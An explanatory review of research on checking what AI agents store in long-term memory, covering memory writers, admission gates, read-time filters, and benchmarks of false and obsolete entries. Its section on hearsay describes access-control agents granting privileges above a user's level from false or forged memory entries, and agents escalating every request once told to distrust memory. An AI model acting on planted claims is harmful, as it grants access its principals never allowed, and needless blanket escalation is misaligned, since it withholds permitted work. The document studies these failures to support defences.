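# Checking what AI agents store in long-term memory, so that false and obsolete facts do not carry into later sessions

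## How agents write long-term memory and read it back

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, usually with tools such as web search or a code interpreter. Many agents also have a long-term memory store, a database outside the model that holds short statements about users, projects and past work. An agent adds statements to the store during one session (a single continuous conversation or task) and reads them back in later sessions, which begin without the text of the earlier ones. The agent then uses these statements as premises for what it does next, whether or not they are true. Research on checking memory is about which statements to add to the store, which to remove, and which to ignore when reading it.

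A language model can use only what it learned in training, which is stored in its parameters, and the text in its context window, the limited amount it can process at once. Ordinary conversation does not change the parameters, and the window empties when the session ends, so an agent needs a separate store to keep facts for later sessions. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy. In the next session, an assistant without memory suggests chicken for dinner.

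Context windows grew from about 8,000 tokens (word pieces) for GPT-4 at its release in 2023 to 200,000 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. This leaves room to paste the whole history into every prompt, but doing so is expensive. In *Evaluating Long-Term Memory for Long-Context Question Answering* (Terranova, Ross and Birch, 2025), each question took about 23,000 tokens when GPT-4o mini was given complete conversations. Retrieving only the ten most relevant remarks took about 650, with broadly comparable accuracy. Pasting in the same material repeatedly also slows responses, as *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) points out. Long prompts can also make answers worse. In *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4o answered 87% of questions correctly when it saw only the relevant sessions and 61% when it had to read a history of about 115,000 tokens. Newer models handle long texts better,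 but long prompts still cost more.

### From a remark to an answer

Suppose that a user named Alice asks an agent for help with her CV and says in passing, "I graduated in 2012."

In the first step, extraction, a component called the memory writer turns conversation into short proposed statements, called candidates. The writer is usually a language model with a special prompt. In Mem0, a widely used memory system, it receives the newest pair of messages, the ten messages before them and a running summary of the whole conversation, and it returns a list of facts. Here it should return "Alice graduated in 2012". The writer has to replace "I" with "Alice" because a later session will not have the conversation that shows who was speaking. For the same reason, the tool instructions in *Uni-Mem* (2026), a system that trains a model to manage memory, require the model to preserve names, dates and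 quantities and to put each new fact in a separate record.

Sypherd and Belle (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Agentic LLM Systems*, suggest storing only information that stands on its own, concerns something lasting such as a user or a recurring task, and will still apply in future conversations. An agent following these criteria would store a user's nut allergy but not the fact that the user has rice, beans and tomatoes in the kitchen today. They also warn that the wording of the prompt matters, because a model asked whether a conversation contains anything useful will probably find something.

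A candidate is *supported* if the conversation up to that point establishes its full meaning. A supported candidate can still be false, because Alice may have misremembered the year or lied about it. Some writers' prompts explicitly require support. One memory-update prompt in *DyadMem* (2026), a benchmark of how agents work with users, requires every addition to be durable, self-contained and supported by the material supplied, and allows the model to leave the memory unchanged. Such an instruction leaves the checking to the same model call that writes the entry.

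Next the system has to place the candidate among the entries it already holds, and for that it needs a way to compare meanings. It uses *embeddings*. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a separate neural network computes from a piece of text. Training arranges these lists so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The usual measure of closeness is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $a$ and $b$:

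$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the products of the numbers at each position in the two lists, and the denominator is the product of the lists' lengths. For example, if a question has the embedding (3, 4) and the entry on Alice's graduation has (4, 3), the numerator is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. An entry about her nut allergy at (4, −3) has a numerator of 12 − 12 = 0, so its similarity is 0 and the system treats it as unrelated to the question.

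Mem0 uses this measure to fetch the ten stored entries closest to the candidate. It then shows them to a language model together with the candidate, and the model picks one of four operations:

- **Add** the candidate as a new entry, if nothing equivalent exists.
- **Update** an existing entry with complementary information. If Alice later names her university, the entry can become "Alice graduated from Leeds in 2012".
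- **Delete** an entry that the new information contradicts, for instance when Alice says that she actually finished in 2013.
- **Ignore** the candidate (Mem0 calls this NOOP, for "no operation"), because the store already covers it.

Systems define updates differently. In Uni-Mem, an update replaces the text of an entry and is meant for corrections, whereas Mem0 defines an update as adding detail. Either kind of update can destroy information. In August 2024, Wu and colleagues had people chat with ChatGPT over three to six short sessions and then ask it a question in a new one. ChatGPT answered 58% of the questions correctly using its memory feature, while the same model answered 92% correctly when it read the full transcript. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important details as the chat went on. Coze, another commercial assistant in the test, often failed to record facts that users had mentioned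 only indirectly.

Months after the system stores "Alice graduated in 2012", with its embedding and usually a date, Alice opens a new session in 2026 and asks how long she has been out of university. In the *retrieval* step, the system computes an embedding for her question, compares it with the embedding of every stored entry and takes the *k* closest entries, where *k* is often ten. The system then pastes these entries into the prompt, and the model uses the graduation year to answer "fourteen years".

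If the writer had stored 2015, the answer would have been eleven years, stated just as confidently. Zhang and Li (2026) observe of this example in *ConsistencyGate* that the wrong year is as relevant to the topic as the right one. Even a retriever that works perfectly will therefore return the wrong year.

### Where a check can go

The sequence leaves two natural places for a check:

conversation → memory writer → **write-time gate** → memory store → retrieval → **read-time filter** → prompt

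A *write-time gate* examines each candidate before it enters the store and admits it, rejects it or merges it with an existing entry. In the simplest form, as Zhang and Li define it, the gate takes a candidate and its source passage and returns 1 to admit the candidate or 0 to reject it. A system without a gate admits every candidate. Because the conversation is still available at this point, a gate can compare "2015" with what Alice wrote. But a wrongly rejected fact is lost for good unless the system also keeps the raw transcript.

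A *read-time filter* checks entries after retrieval and before the model uses them. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that work over many sessions, includes one. It retrieves a broad pool of entries, then removes any that are no longer active, belong to another code repository, have passed their validity date or have an active replacement. Removed entries get a score of minus infinity, so they stay out however similar they are to the query. A read-time filter can use information that did not exist when the entry was written, namely the current question and everything that has happened since. If Alice changes jobs, for example, the entry about her old employer was correct when it was stored, so a check at that time could not have flagged it as obsolete.

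*Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a filter can only choose among the entries that retrieval returned. If *k* is ten and ten misleading entries are closer to the question than the true one, the true one never reaches the filter.

The model that picks among Mem0's four operations compares a candidate fact with the store, not with the conversation, so it doesn't check whether the conversation supports the fact. If a false candidate is on a new topic, the store has no entry to compare it with, and Mem0's own definitions call for adding it. *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested teams of six agents that shared one store, in fictional scenarios where the false claims were known. With no other policy in front of it, Mem0 left a false belief in the store in 50 to 62% of runs, depending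 on the model, compared with 50 to 63% for a plain store that kept everything. Mem0 did remove many duplicates, mostly by merging new false claims into false entries that were already there.

### Designs from 2021 to 2025

Chatbots stored notes on conversations before today's agents existed. In *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (2021), Xu, Szlam and Weston built a chatbot that summarised each conversation as it happened and saved the summaries for later sessions.

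MemoryBank, which Zhong, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *MemoryBank*, built for companion chatbots, keeps every turn of every conversation with its date, along with daily summaries and a portrait of the user's personality. It retrieves by embedding and forgets by a hand-set rule, borrowed from the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus's work on human forgetting:

$$R=e^{-t/S}$$

Here *R* is the retention of a memory, *t* the time since it last came up and *S* its strength. Strength starts at 1. Each time the system recalls the memory, *S* rises by 1 and *t* resets to 0. After one unit of time, retention is 0.37 for a memory the system has never recalled and 0.61 for one it has recalled once. The formula does not include accuracy, so a false memory also fades more slowly each time the system recalls it.

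*MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders and colleagues, 2023) treats the context window like a computer's working memory and outside storage like its disk. The model has functions for saving, editing and searching its own memory. When the window reaches a threshold such as 70% full, the system warns the model, which can then select important information to save. When the window is full, the system replaces a batch of the oldest messages with a summary but keeps the originals in a searchable log. On questions about earlier chat sessions, GPT-4 answered 32% correctly when it had only a summary of those sessions and 93% with MemGPT.

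MemGPT lets the model decide what to save and what to look up, as the systems of 2025 do. Later papers sometimes describe it as ranking memories by fixed rules such as recency, but such rules govern only the removal of old messages from the context window.

*A-MEM* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that stores each memory as a note with the original text, a date, keywords, tags, a short description, an embedding and links to related notes. A language model writes the keywords, tags and description. When a new note arrives, the model also reads the most similar old notes and may revise their descriptions, keywords and tags. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that the released code uses two model calls, one to write the note and one to link it and revise its neighbours. A mistaken new note can therefore change how the system describes a correct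 old one.

None of the four designs explicitly tests whether the conversation supports a candidate memory. MemGPT validates the model's function calls before running them, but this catches malformed commands, not factual errors such as a wrong year. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) noted the same gap across this generation of systems in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, where they proposed A-MAC, a gate that scores each candidate on five signals.

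### Measuring a memory store

A small example can define the usual measures. Suppose a memory writer proposes 18 candidate entries, 12 supported and 6 unsupported. A gate admits 8 of the supported candidates and 2 of the unsupported ones, so the store holds 10 entries.

The *contamination rate* is the share of entries in the store that are false or unsupported, here 2/10 or 20%. *Admission precision* is the share of admitted candidates that should have been admitted: 8/10, or 0.80. When "should have been admitted" means "is correct", precision is simply 1 minus the contamination rate. *Admission recall* is the share of good candidates that got in: 8/12, or 0.67. The gate has thrown away four good facts, and looking at the store alone would never reveal it. *F1* combines precision *P* and recall *R* in one number:

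$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}=\frac{2\times 0.80\times 0.67}{0.80+0.67}\approx 0.73$$

Without the gate, all 18 candidates enter the store. Contamination rises to 33%, precision falls to 0.67, recall rises to 1, and F1 is 0.80. The ungated store therefore scores higher on F1, although a third of its entries are wrong. F1 treats admitting a false fact and losing a true one as equally bad, but they may not be for an agent that books flights or keeps medical notes.

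Precision figures from Zhang and Li and from A-MAC measure different things because the two papers define a good candidate differently. Zhang and Li count a candidate as good if it is correct according to its source. In A-MAC, a good candidate is one that later tasks will need, so a true but useless statement lowers precision.

Studies also use F1 to score answers. In this use, it measures the word overlap between the agent's answer and a reference answer, which can be badly misleading about factual accuracy. Chhikara and colleagues compare "Alice was born in March" with "Alice is born in July". Three of the five words match, so F1 is 0.6 even though the month is wrong. Many studies therefore have a second language model judge whether the answer is right.

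Most of the experiments draw on three collections of conversations:

- **MSC** (Multi-Session Chat), which Xu, Szlam and Weston released in 2021, contains chats between paid volunteers who play assigned characters over up to five short sessions, with imagined gaps of hours or days.
- **LoCoMo**, from Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, contains much longer conversations between pairs of model-driven characters, which human annotators then edited. The released set has ten, with an average of 27 sessions and 588 turns each, by the count in *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025).
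- **LongMemEval** hides the answers to 500 questions in chats between a user and an assistant, in histories of about 115,000 or 1.5 million tokens, and some of its questions concern facts that change along the way.

LoCoMo is among the most popular of these benchmarks, but it has known faults. *We audited LoCoMo* (penfieldlabs, 2026) reports errors in the answer key for 99 of the 1,540 standard questions, including some invented facts. The language model that judged answers also accepted up to 63% of the answers that the auditors had deliberately made wrong. Small differences between systems' LoCoMo scores may therefore mean very little.

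## How false statements get into memory and spread

A wrong fact about Alice can come from the memory writer, from the assistant or from Alice herself, and a check that catches one of these mistakes may miss another. False entries arise in at least five ways:

- **Invention.** The memory writer stores something that nobody said. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *MEMGUARD*, give the example of a conversation that never touches on the user's job, followed by the entry "User is a senior PM at Google."
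- **A changed detail.** The writer distorts a real statement. In another of their examples, a user has a shellfish allergy serious enough to carry an EpiPen, and the entry reads "User is mildly sensitive to shellfish."
- **An inference stored as fact.** "I've been stressed at work lately" becomes "User has anxiety disorder."
- **A dropped hedge.** The writer keeps the claim and removes the doubt. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave the memory product Zep remarks of the form "rumor has it X was promoted to admin". For 11 of 12 people, Zep recorded the promotion as a plain fact.
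- **A false claim, faithfully recorded.** Alice may misremember the year she graduated. The assistant can be the source too. In an example from Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *HaluMem*, the assistant recalls that the user's friends Linda and Mark were supportive. The user replies with thanks and speaks of Linda and Joseph, but the memory system stores Mark.

A check for whether the conversation supports an entry can in principle catch the first four cases, because those entries go beyond what the conversation establishes. It cannot catch Alice's own mistake, and it can catch the Mark case only if it does not accept the assistant's words as evidence about the user.

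### Which stage is at fault

Ha and colleagues took 300 wrong answers that existing memory systems had given on the LoCoMo benchmark and had GPT-5.2 trace each one to a stage of the memory process, such as writing or retrieval. When the conversation did not contain the answer and the system should have declined to answer, GPT-5.2 traced 97.7% of the errors to writing. When the conversation did contain the answer, it traced 63.8% to retrieval. Human checkers agreed with 93% of its detailed labels.

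The 97.7% is probably too high because of the order of the procedure's checks. The procedure first checks whether any entry in the store could plausibly have led to the made-up answer, and if so, it counts a writing error. Otherwise, it checks the retrieved entries. But retrieved entries come from the store, so almost no cases are left for the second check. If a model reads that a user exercises regularly and makes up a blood type, the procedure can count a writing error even though the entry is sound.

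HaluMem, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, tests the stages separately. It follows 20 fictional users through many years of jobs, illnesses and changing tastes. For each session there is a list of facts that a memory system should store, and the benchmark makes three comparisons:

- **Extraction.** After each session, it reads out what the system stored from that session and compares this with the list.
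- **Updating.** For each fact that has changed, it fetches the ten closest entries and checks whether they contain the new version.
- **Question answering.** GPT-4o answers questions about the user from the 20 entries that the system retrieves.

GPT-4o also does the scoring. The conversations contain traps, in which the assistant mentions something false but similar to a real fact and the user does not confirm it.

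The Medium version has 14,948 facts and 3,467 questions, with about 160,000 tokens of conversation per user. The Long version has about as many facts and questions but adds irrelevant dialogue to extend each user's history to a million tokens. Human annotators checked 700 sessions of the Medium version and rated 95.7% of the material correct.

The table gives percentages for the Medium version, then the Long one. "Facts stored" is recall on the listed facts, "entries correct" is the accuracy of everything the system extracted, and "traps avoided" is the share of the assistant's false claims that the system left out.

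| System | Facts stored | Entries correct | Traps avoided | Updates correct | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0 | 43 / 3 | 61 / 46 | 57 / 88 | 26 / 1 | 53 / 28 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43 / 2 | 62 / 41 | 56 / 88 | 25 / 1 | 55 / 32 |
| Memobase | 15 / 6 | 32 / 26 | 81 / 85 | 5 / 4 | 35 / 34 |
| MemOS | 74 / 82 | 60 / 44 | 45 / 29 | 62 / 65 | 67 / 64 |
| Supermemory | 42 / 53 | 61 / 30 | 52 / 37 | 16 / 17 | 54 / 54 |
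| Zep | – | – | – | 47 / 37 | 55 / 50 |

Zep has no extraction scores because it offers no way to read out what it stored from a single session.

Even on the Medium version, no system's entries were more than 62% accurate. MemOS captured the most facts, but it wrote about 72,000 entries to do so and failed to avoid more than half of the traps. Mem0 avoided far more traps on the Long version than on the Medium one, mainly because it had almost stopped writing entries, and a system that stores nothing would avoid every trap.

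Chen and colleagues conclude that errors in extracting and updating memories carry through to the answers. The scores support this for missing facts. Most failed updates were omissions, which the paper attributes largely to the old fact never having been stored. When Mem0's recall fell sharply on the Long version, the share of questions it left unanswered because it lacked the needed memory rose from 28% to 55%.

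The evidence is weaker for false entries. The accuracy of Supermemory's entries halved between the two versions, yet it answered 54% of questions correctly and 22% wrongly in both. Many of its extra bad entries probably concerned the padding, which the questions did not cover. HaluMem does not test the effect of false entries directly, by planting particular ones and checking which answers change. Several of its authors also work on MemOS, the system with the best answers.

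Ha and colleagues propose MemGuard, a system designed to stop different kinds of memory entry from corrupting each other. Suppose an agent needs to store a warning that ibuprofen can trigger symptoms in people with asthma, and also the fact that a friend of the user took ibuprofen for a headache and felt better. The agent may wrongly turn the friend's experience into a general rule that ibuprofen works for headaches, and lose the warning.

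MemGuard sorts candidate memories into separate stores for lasting facts, events and rules of behaviour. It compares a new candidate only with entries of the same kind, so an event cannot overwrite a fact, and it records links between the stores in a graph. At retrieval, a model sets how many entries to take from each store. MemGuard also rereads the conversation to find facts that the memory writer missed, but this second reading is not meant to find facts that the writer made up.

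On HaluMem, MemGuard stored 90% of the listed facts, and its entries were 90% accurate. The best earlier results were 74% and 62%. But MemGuard answered only 60% of the questions correctly, fewer than MemOS. The comparison is uneven because MemGuard ran on GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-4.1 as the judge, while the other systems' scores came from GPT-4o in both roles. When Ha and colleagues reran MemGuard with GPT-4o on a fifth of the data, its entries were 75% accurate, still well ahead of the others. Because of the extra processing, MemGuard took about 18 seconds to write ten entries, compared with 0.2 seconds for MemOS.

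### When hearsay becomes fact

An entry that has lost its hedge stays on topic and may be true, so it is easy to overlook. Kwon tested how such entries affect an agent's decisions. A fictional employee, also called Alice, is a viewer, the lowest access level, below editor, admin and owner. In one session, somebody mentions in passing that she is now an admin, which is false. In a later session, an access-control agent receives the stored memory and decides whether to grant or deny each of Alice's requests, or to escalate it if it cannot reliably tell her level.

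Mem0 and LangMem, a memory library from LangChain, both rewrite conversation into short facts. In every test, both stored the claim that Alice had been promoted to admin as an established fact, while a control that kept each message word for word never did. Mem0 produced "Alice was promoted to admin around June 19, 2026" from an aside between a remark about a broken coffee machine and a goodbye.

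These results overstate how much doubt the two products removed. Kwon's measure counts an entry as rewritten if it asserts the access level without a word such as "said" or "noted". The control puts "user:" in front of every message, which counts as such a word, so no control entry could be counted as rewritten. Most of the planted sentences also contained no hedge to remove, such as the one that begins "Just confirming Alice now has admin access".

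The test of Zep is better evidence because the input contained real hedges. Zep usually dropped "rumor has it" and dropped the name of the source in all 12 cases, but it never restated "probably an admin" as fact.

Kwon tested which part of the rewriting matters by leaving out the memory products and putting different wordings of the false claim directly into the agent's prompt. The table shows the share of 72 requests that each model wrongly granted.

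| Wording of the claim | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Alice's clearance is admin" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The same, as stated by a user | 0.81 | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The same, from a forged "system of record" | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| The same, with "probably" added | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
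| The same, passed on as a rumour | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A user thinks she is an admin | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Recorded but never verified | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A rate of 0.81 means that the agent gave Alice everything an admin is allowed to have and refused only what required an owner. Naming a source made little difference, except with Haiku, and a forged source worked as well as no source. Wording that expressed doubt had a large effect.

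The word "reportedly" was an exception, as four of the five models granted as many requests based on "Alice is reportedly an admin" as on the flat statement. In their written reasoning, GPT-4o mini and Llama never treated the word as a sign of doubt. Sonnet usually wrote that the claim was unverified but granted the request anyway. A stronger model, GPT-5.4, wrongly granted only 5% of requests based on such hearsay, so the weakness may matter less in newer models.

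When Alice was an admin but the memory flatly stated that she was only a viewer, all three models that Kwon tested denied her every legitimate request, so the agents were not simply inclined to say yes. Naming a source again made no difference in a second task, where the agents decided whether to approve expenses based on a remembered budget.

Labeling such entries as unverified is at best a partial remedy. With Mem0's entry and no label, all five models wrongly granted 72% of the requests. With the label, they still granted between 28% and 52%, and Sonnet did worst. In a separate test without a memory product, the label had no effect on GPT-4o mini or Qwen. Kwon's explanation is that a model can ignore a label beside a confident sentence more easily than doubt expressed within the sentence.

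The wrong grants stopped when the agents were told not to trust the memory and to escalate any decision that depended on it, but the agents then escalated every request, even when the memory was correct. When the three models tested had access to a staff directory as a second source, they made every decision correctly. The directory was accurate by design, so the test does not show what happens when both sources are wrong.

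Kwon also changed the memory writer's prompt so that it kept hedges and attributions. Wrong grants based on hearsay fell from 0.45 to 0.10, and users' confident statements were still recorded as confident. The new prompt does not stop attackers, because they can state a lie confidently.

The same harm can occur without an attacker or any false statement. In another set of sessions, Alice had become an admin and later lost the role. When the same session mentioned the loss, Mem0 and LangMem both corrected their entries, and Sonnet granted nothing above her level. When she lost the role in a session that the agent never saw, the old entry stayed, and Sonnet wrongly granted 69% of the requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

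All of these scenarios are small and built by hand, and the two rates for the outdated role are each based on 16 decisions. The results show that a confident entry can lead an agent to act wrongly, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

### Why a stored error does more harm than a spoken one

If an assistant gets Alice's graduation year wrong in conversation, she may notice, and her original remark is still in the context window. A later session has only the stored entry, so the model cannot check it against what she said. In one of Kwon's tests, models received a note that gave a wrong answer without the working behind it. When the note presented the answer as settled, they repeated it in 50 to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

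A false entry can also keep an agent from finding evidence that the entry is wrong. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls an online service, gets several timeouts and stores the conclusion that the service failed. The cause may have been a temporary limit on requests, but the agent avoids the service in later sessions, so it never finds out that the service works again.

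An agent also reuses a stored error, sometimes many times. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines this in agents that learn from their own past work. Their memory holds worked examples rather than facts about users. Each example pairs an earlier task with what the agent did, and the agent retrieves the most similar ones to guide each new task. The three agents tested ran on GPT-4o mini. One answered questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path, and one identified attacks in network traffic. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent got right under four rules for adding examples.

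| What the agent added to its store | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9 | 40.5 | 60.3 |
| Everything | 13.0 | 32.5 | 60.0 |
| Work that a language model approved | 31.4 | 37.0 | 60.7 |
| Work that matched the correct answer | 38.9 | 50.9 | 63.3 |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, and clearly worse for the first two agents. Using a language model as the gate helped a great deal with hospital records, but in the driving task the agent still did worse than if it had stored nothing new. The strictest gate did best on all three tasks, but it relied on correct answers that an agent would not have in real use.

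Xiong and colleagues attribute these results to the agents' tendency to copy stored outputs. The more a retrieved task resembled the current one, the more the agent's output resembled the stored output, whether or not that output was right. To measure the effect of the errors, they compared the driving agent with a version that retrieved the same tasks but saw the correct path for each. When the agent stored everything, or used the language model as a gate, it fell further behind this version over time, as one would expect if old errors were producing new ones that were then stored. With the strict gate, it gradually caught up.

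The researchers also tried deleting examples that had repeatedly led to poor results. When results were judged against the correct answers, accuracy on the hospital records task rose from 38.9% to 42.7%. But an unreliable judge can cause good examples to be deleted along with bad ones. When the language model judged the results, accuracy on the network attack task fell from 60.7% to 53.1%.

Agents can also mislead themselves with notes on their own failures. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) examined logs of agents doing tasks in a simulated household with Reflexion, a method in which an agent that fails writes down what went wrong and reads the note before trying again. In 16 of the 50 tasks that needed at least one note, the agent kept writing nearly the same note, and none of the 121 notes on these tasks mentioned the right object. In one case, the agent had to put a cool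 mug in a coffee machine. All 14 of its notes were about a tomato and a microwave, although the simulator restated the correct task at every attempt.

Dixit and colleagues then reran the 16 tasks, wiping the memory before each attempt. The agent solved two of them right away, though they had taken seven and eight attempts with its notes. It still failed the other 14, so for most of these tasks the false notes were not the only obstacle. The logs came from GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model. GPT-4o mini always named the right object but also solved only two of the 16.

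Finally, an agent can derive new entries from a false one. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how this could happen in agents that draw general rules from their past attempts. A faulty rule shapes the agent's attempt at the next task, which the agent then records. When it later reviews its records for lessons, it may arrive at the same faulty rule again. Deleting the original rule would not help by then, because the records and the newer rules remain.

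Wang and colleagues tested whether keeping rules does harm by comparing agents that stored the rules they derived with agents that used each rule once and discarded it. Both kept records of their attempts. Discarding the rules gave better results in all four comparisons. On household tasks, Llama 4 Scout succeeded 55% of the time when it discarded rules and 27% when it kept them. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96% and 93%.

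The direct evidence from Wang and colleagues is a correlation, which does not prove that faulty rules lead to more faulty rules. They flagged a rule as harmful if the agent succeeded less often on tasks where it had retrieved that rule. In most of the settings they examined, rules derived from attempts that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves. Hard tasks could explain why both the original and derived rules were flagged. Reused errors also need not always do much harm. On 30 other tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 23% of the time without any stored skills, 40% with correct ones and 20% with deliberately wrong ones, so it completed about one fewer task with wrong skills than with none.

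Rewriting a memory does not reliably remove an error. *KEEPER* (2026) calls false claims that survive each new version "self-consistency bias". Screening new rules before storing them can help. When Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assess each new rule first, an agent that kept its rules went from 39% to 46% success on online shopping tasks. But when they gave the screened rules to the agent that normally discarded its rules, its success rate fell from 56% to 44%.

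## How true facts become obsolete in memory

Unlike a false entry, an obsolete one was true when the system stored it, so a write-time gate was right to admit it.

*TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that saves a travel plan and then leaves its team. While it is away, its teammates book a different hotel. When the agent returns, the plan is still on topic and still matches what the team had agreed before, but following it would lead to the wrong hotel.

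A system therefore has to deal with obsolete entries after storage. It can act when later evidence arrives, such as Alice mentioning that she has moved, or when an entry reaches the end of its expected lifetime. "Alice is in Chicago until Friday" is doubtful by Saturday even if she never mentions Chicago again. Sometimes neither happens, as when Alice lost her admin role in a session that the agent never saw and the entry for that role had no end date.

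### How new evidence conflicts with an old entry

Later evidence can make an entry obsolete in three ways:

- **Explicit correction.** Alice says, "I don't live in Seattle any more." The message names the old fact, so a search for similar entries will probably find it.
- **Implicit conflict about the same attribute.** A user who once said they live in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. Both remarks are about where the user lives, but nobody says that the first is out of date.
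- **Knock-on conflict.** A user cycles to work every day. Months later, the user reports a broken leg and asks how to recover. The message is not about commuting, but it makes the cycling entry a bad basis for travel advice.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, use the examples of the move and the broken leg to define implicit conflicts, which include knock-on conflicts. Their definition has two conditions. First, the new message must rule out the old belief:

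$$m_n \models_K \neg v_o(a)$$

Here $a$ is an attribute of the user, such as home city, and $v_o(a)$ is the value that an earlier message supported, such as Seattle. The new message is $m_n$, and $K$ is general knowledge. The formula means that the new message, combined with general knowledge, implies that the old value no longer holds. Second, no message after the earlier one, up to and including the new one, may explicitly deny or correct the old value.

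Knock-on conflicts are especially hard for a memory store to handle. A message about a leg injury from basketball has little in common with an entry about cycling to work, so a system that compares each candidate with the most similar stored entries may never check the cycling entry. The conflict is also temporary, because the leg will heal. A system that deletes the entry loses a fact that will probably be true again. The questions in STALE are set while the new circumstances should still apply, so they do not test whether a system restores the old fact.

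A message does not always make clear which stored facts it rules out. In another STALE example, a user has grown accustomed to the pace of life in Portland, then later mentions finding a bark scorpion in a boot, driven indoors by relentless dry heat. Chao and colleagues count this as a knock-on conflict because neither the climate nor the scorpion fits Portland.

It isn't safe to infer that the user has moved, because they could be on holiday or working away for a month. The message is better evidence of where the boot was than of where its owner lives. The broken-leg case reasons from a cause to its effect, since a broken leg prevents cycling, but this example reasons back from the scorpion to moving, which is only one possible cause. Strictly, the example fails the first condition. The review rules for STALE call for rejecting pairs that depend only on "loose logical association", and this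 one comes close.

A careful agent would keep the Portland entry, mark it as doubtful and ask the user. STALE's scoring only partly allows for this. When asked whether the user still lives in Portland, an agent passes if it recognises that the entry may be out of date. When the user asks for practical help, the agent must adapt to the new circumstances and fails if its response is too vague, even though it cannot tell from the scorpion where the user lives now.

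### How agents do on STALE

STALE has 400 scenarios, half of them conflicts about the same attribute and half knock-on conflicts. Language models wrote the scenarios, and human experts reviewed them. The old and new messages appear in separate sessions within a history of 50 sessions and about 150,000 tokens. Each scenario comes with three questions:

- **Noticing the change.** Does the user still commute by bike?
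- **Rejecting a false premise.** Since the user enjoys cycling to work, which scenic route should they try tomorrow?
- **Acting on the change.** The user asks for the best way to get to the office, without mentioning the bike or the leg.

A language model judged the answers and agreed with human judges 95.8% of the time. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for conflicts about the same attribute and then for knock-on conflicts. The first four rows are models that read the history directly, and the rest are memory systems, all running on GPT-4o mini.

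| System | Noticing the change | Rejecting a false premise | Acting on the change | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92 / 69 | 30 / 14 | 71 / 55 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76 / 42 | 4 / 3.5 | 39 / 23 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 35 / 9 | 2 / 2 | 29 / 17 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 30 / 9.5 | 0 / 0 | 11 / 1.5 | 8.7 |
| LightMem | 52.5 / 21.5 | 1 / 0.5 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 17.8 |
| Mem0 | 17 / 3.5 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6.5 | 8.3 |
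| LiCoMemory | 15.5 / 1.5 | 0.5 / 1.5 | 22.5 / 4 | 7.6 |
| Zep | 10 / 3 | 0 / 1 | 19 / 3 | 6.0 |
| A-MEM | 13.5 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 7.5 / 1.5 | 5.1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.2%, the highest of any existing model or memory system, though CUPMem, a prototype that Chao and colleagues designed for this problem, reached 68%. Knock-on conflicts were harder for nearly every system, and questions with false premises were the hardest. Gemini 3.1 Pro detected 92% of changes to the same attribute when asked directly, but when a question assumed the old fact was still true, it rejected that premise only 30% of the time.

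Most of the memory systems did worse than GPT-4o mini alone, but the comparison favours GPT-4o mini. The full history did not fit in the model's context window, so Chao and colleagues removed some unrelated sessions and always kept the two relevant ones. The memory systems had to find the relevant messages in the full history.

LightMem, the best of these systems, usually found the new evidence but failed to use it. When the question contained a false premise, the new evidence was among the 20 retrieved entries 77.5% of the time, but LightMem still answered wrongly in 99% of those cases. Earlier, when the new evidence first arrived, LightMem's search for related entries found the old one 60.5% of the time, but the system classified only 3.3% of these old entries as needing an update.

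Newer models have done better on some versions of the test. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 400 scenarios, giving it a few thousand tokens of retrieved text instead of the full history. It scored 38%. Retrieval found both the old and the new statement only 58% of the time, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. Adding a step that checks a draft answer against changes in the user's circumstances raised the score to 74%.

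In the *TRACE* study, Xiong and colleagues turned knock-on conflicts from STALE into a different task, in which an agent rejoins a team after the other members have changed the shared plans. In the baseline condition, Gemini 3 Flash scored 70%, Qwen3.5-122B 28% and DeepSeek V4 Flash 22%. Because the tasks differ, these scores are hard to compare with those from STALE. Neither study tested the strongest models available by the end of 2026.

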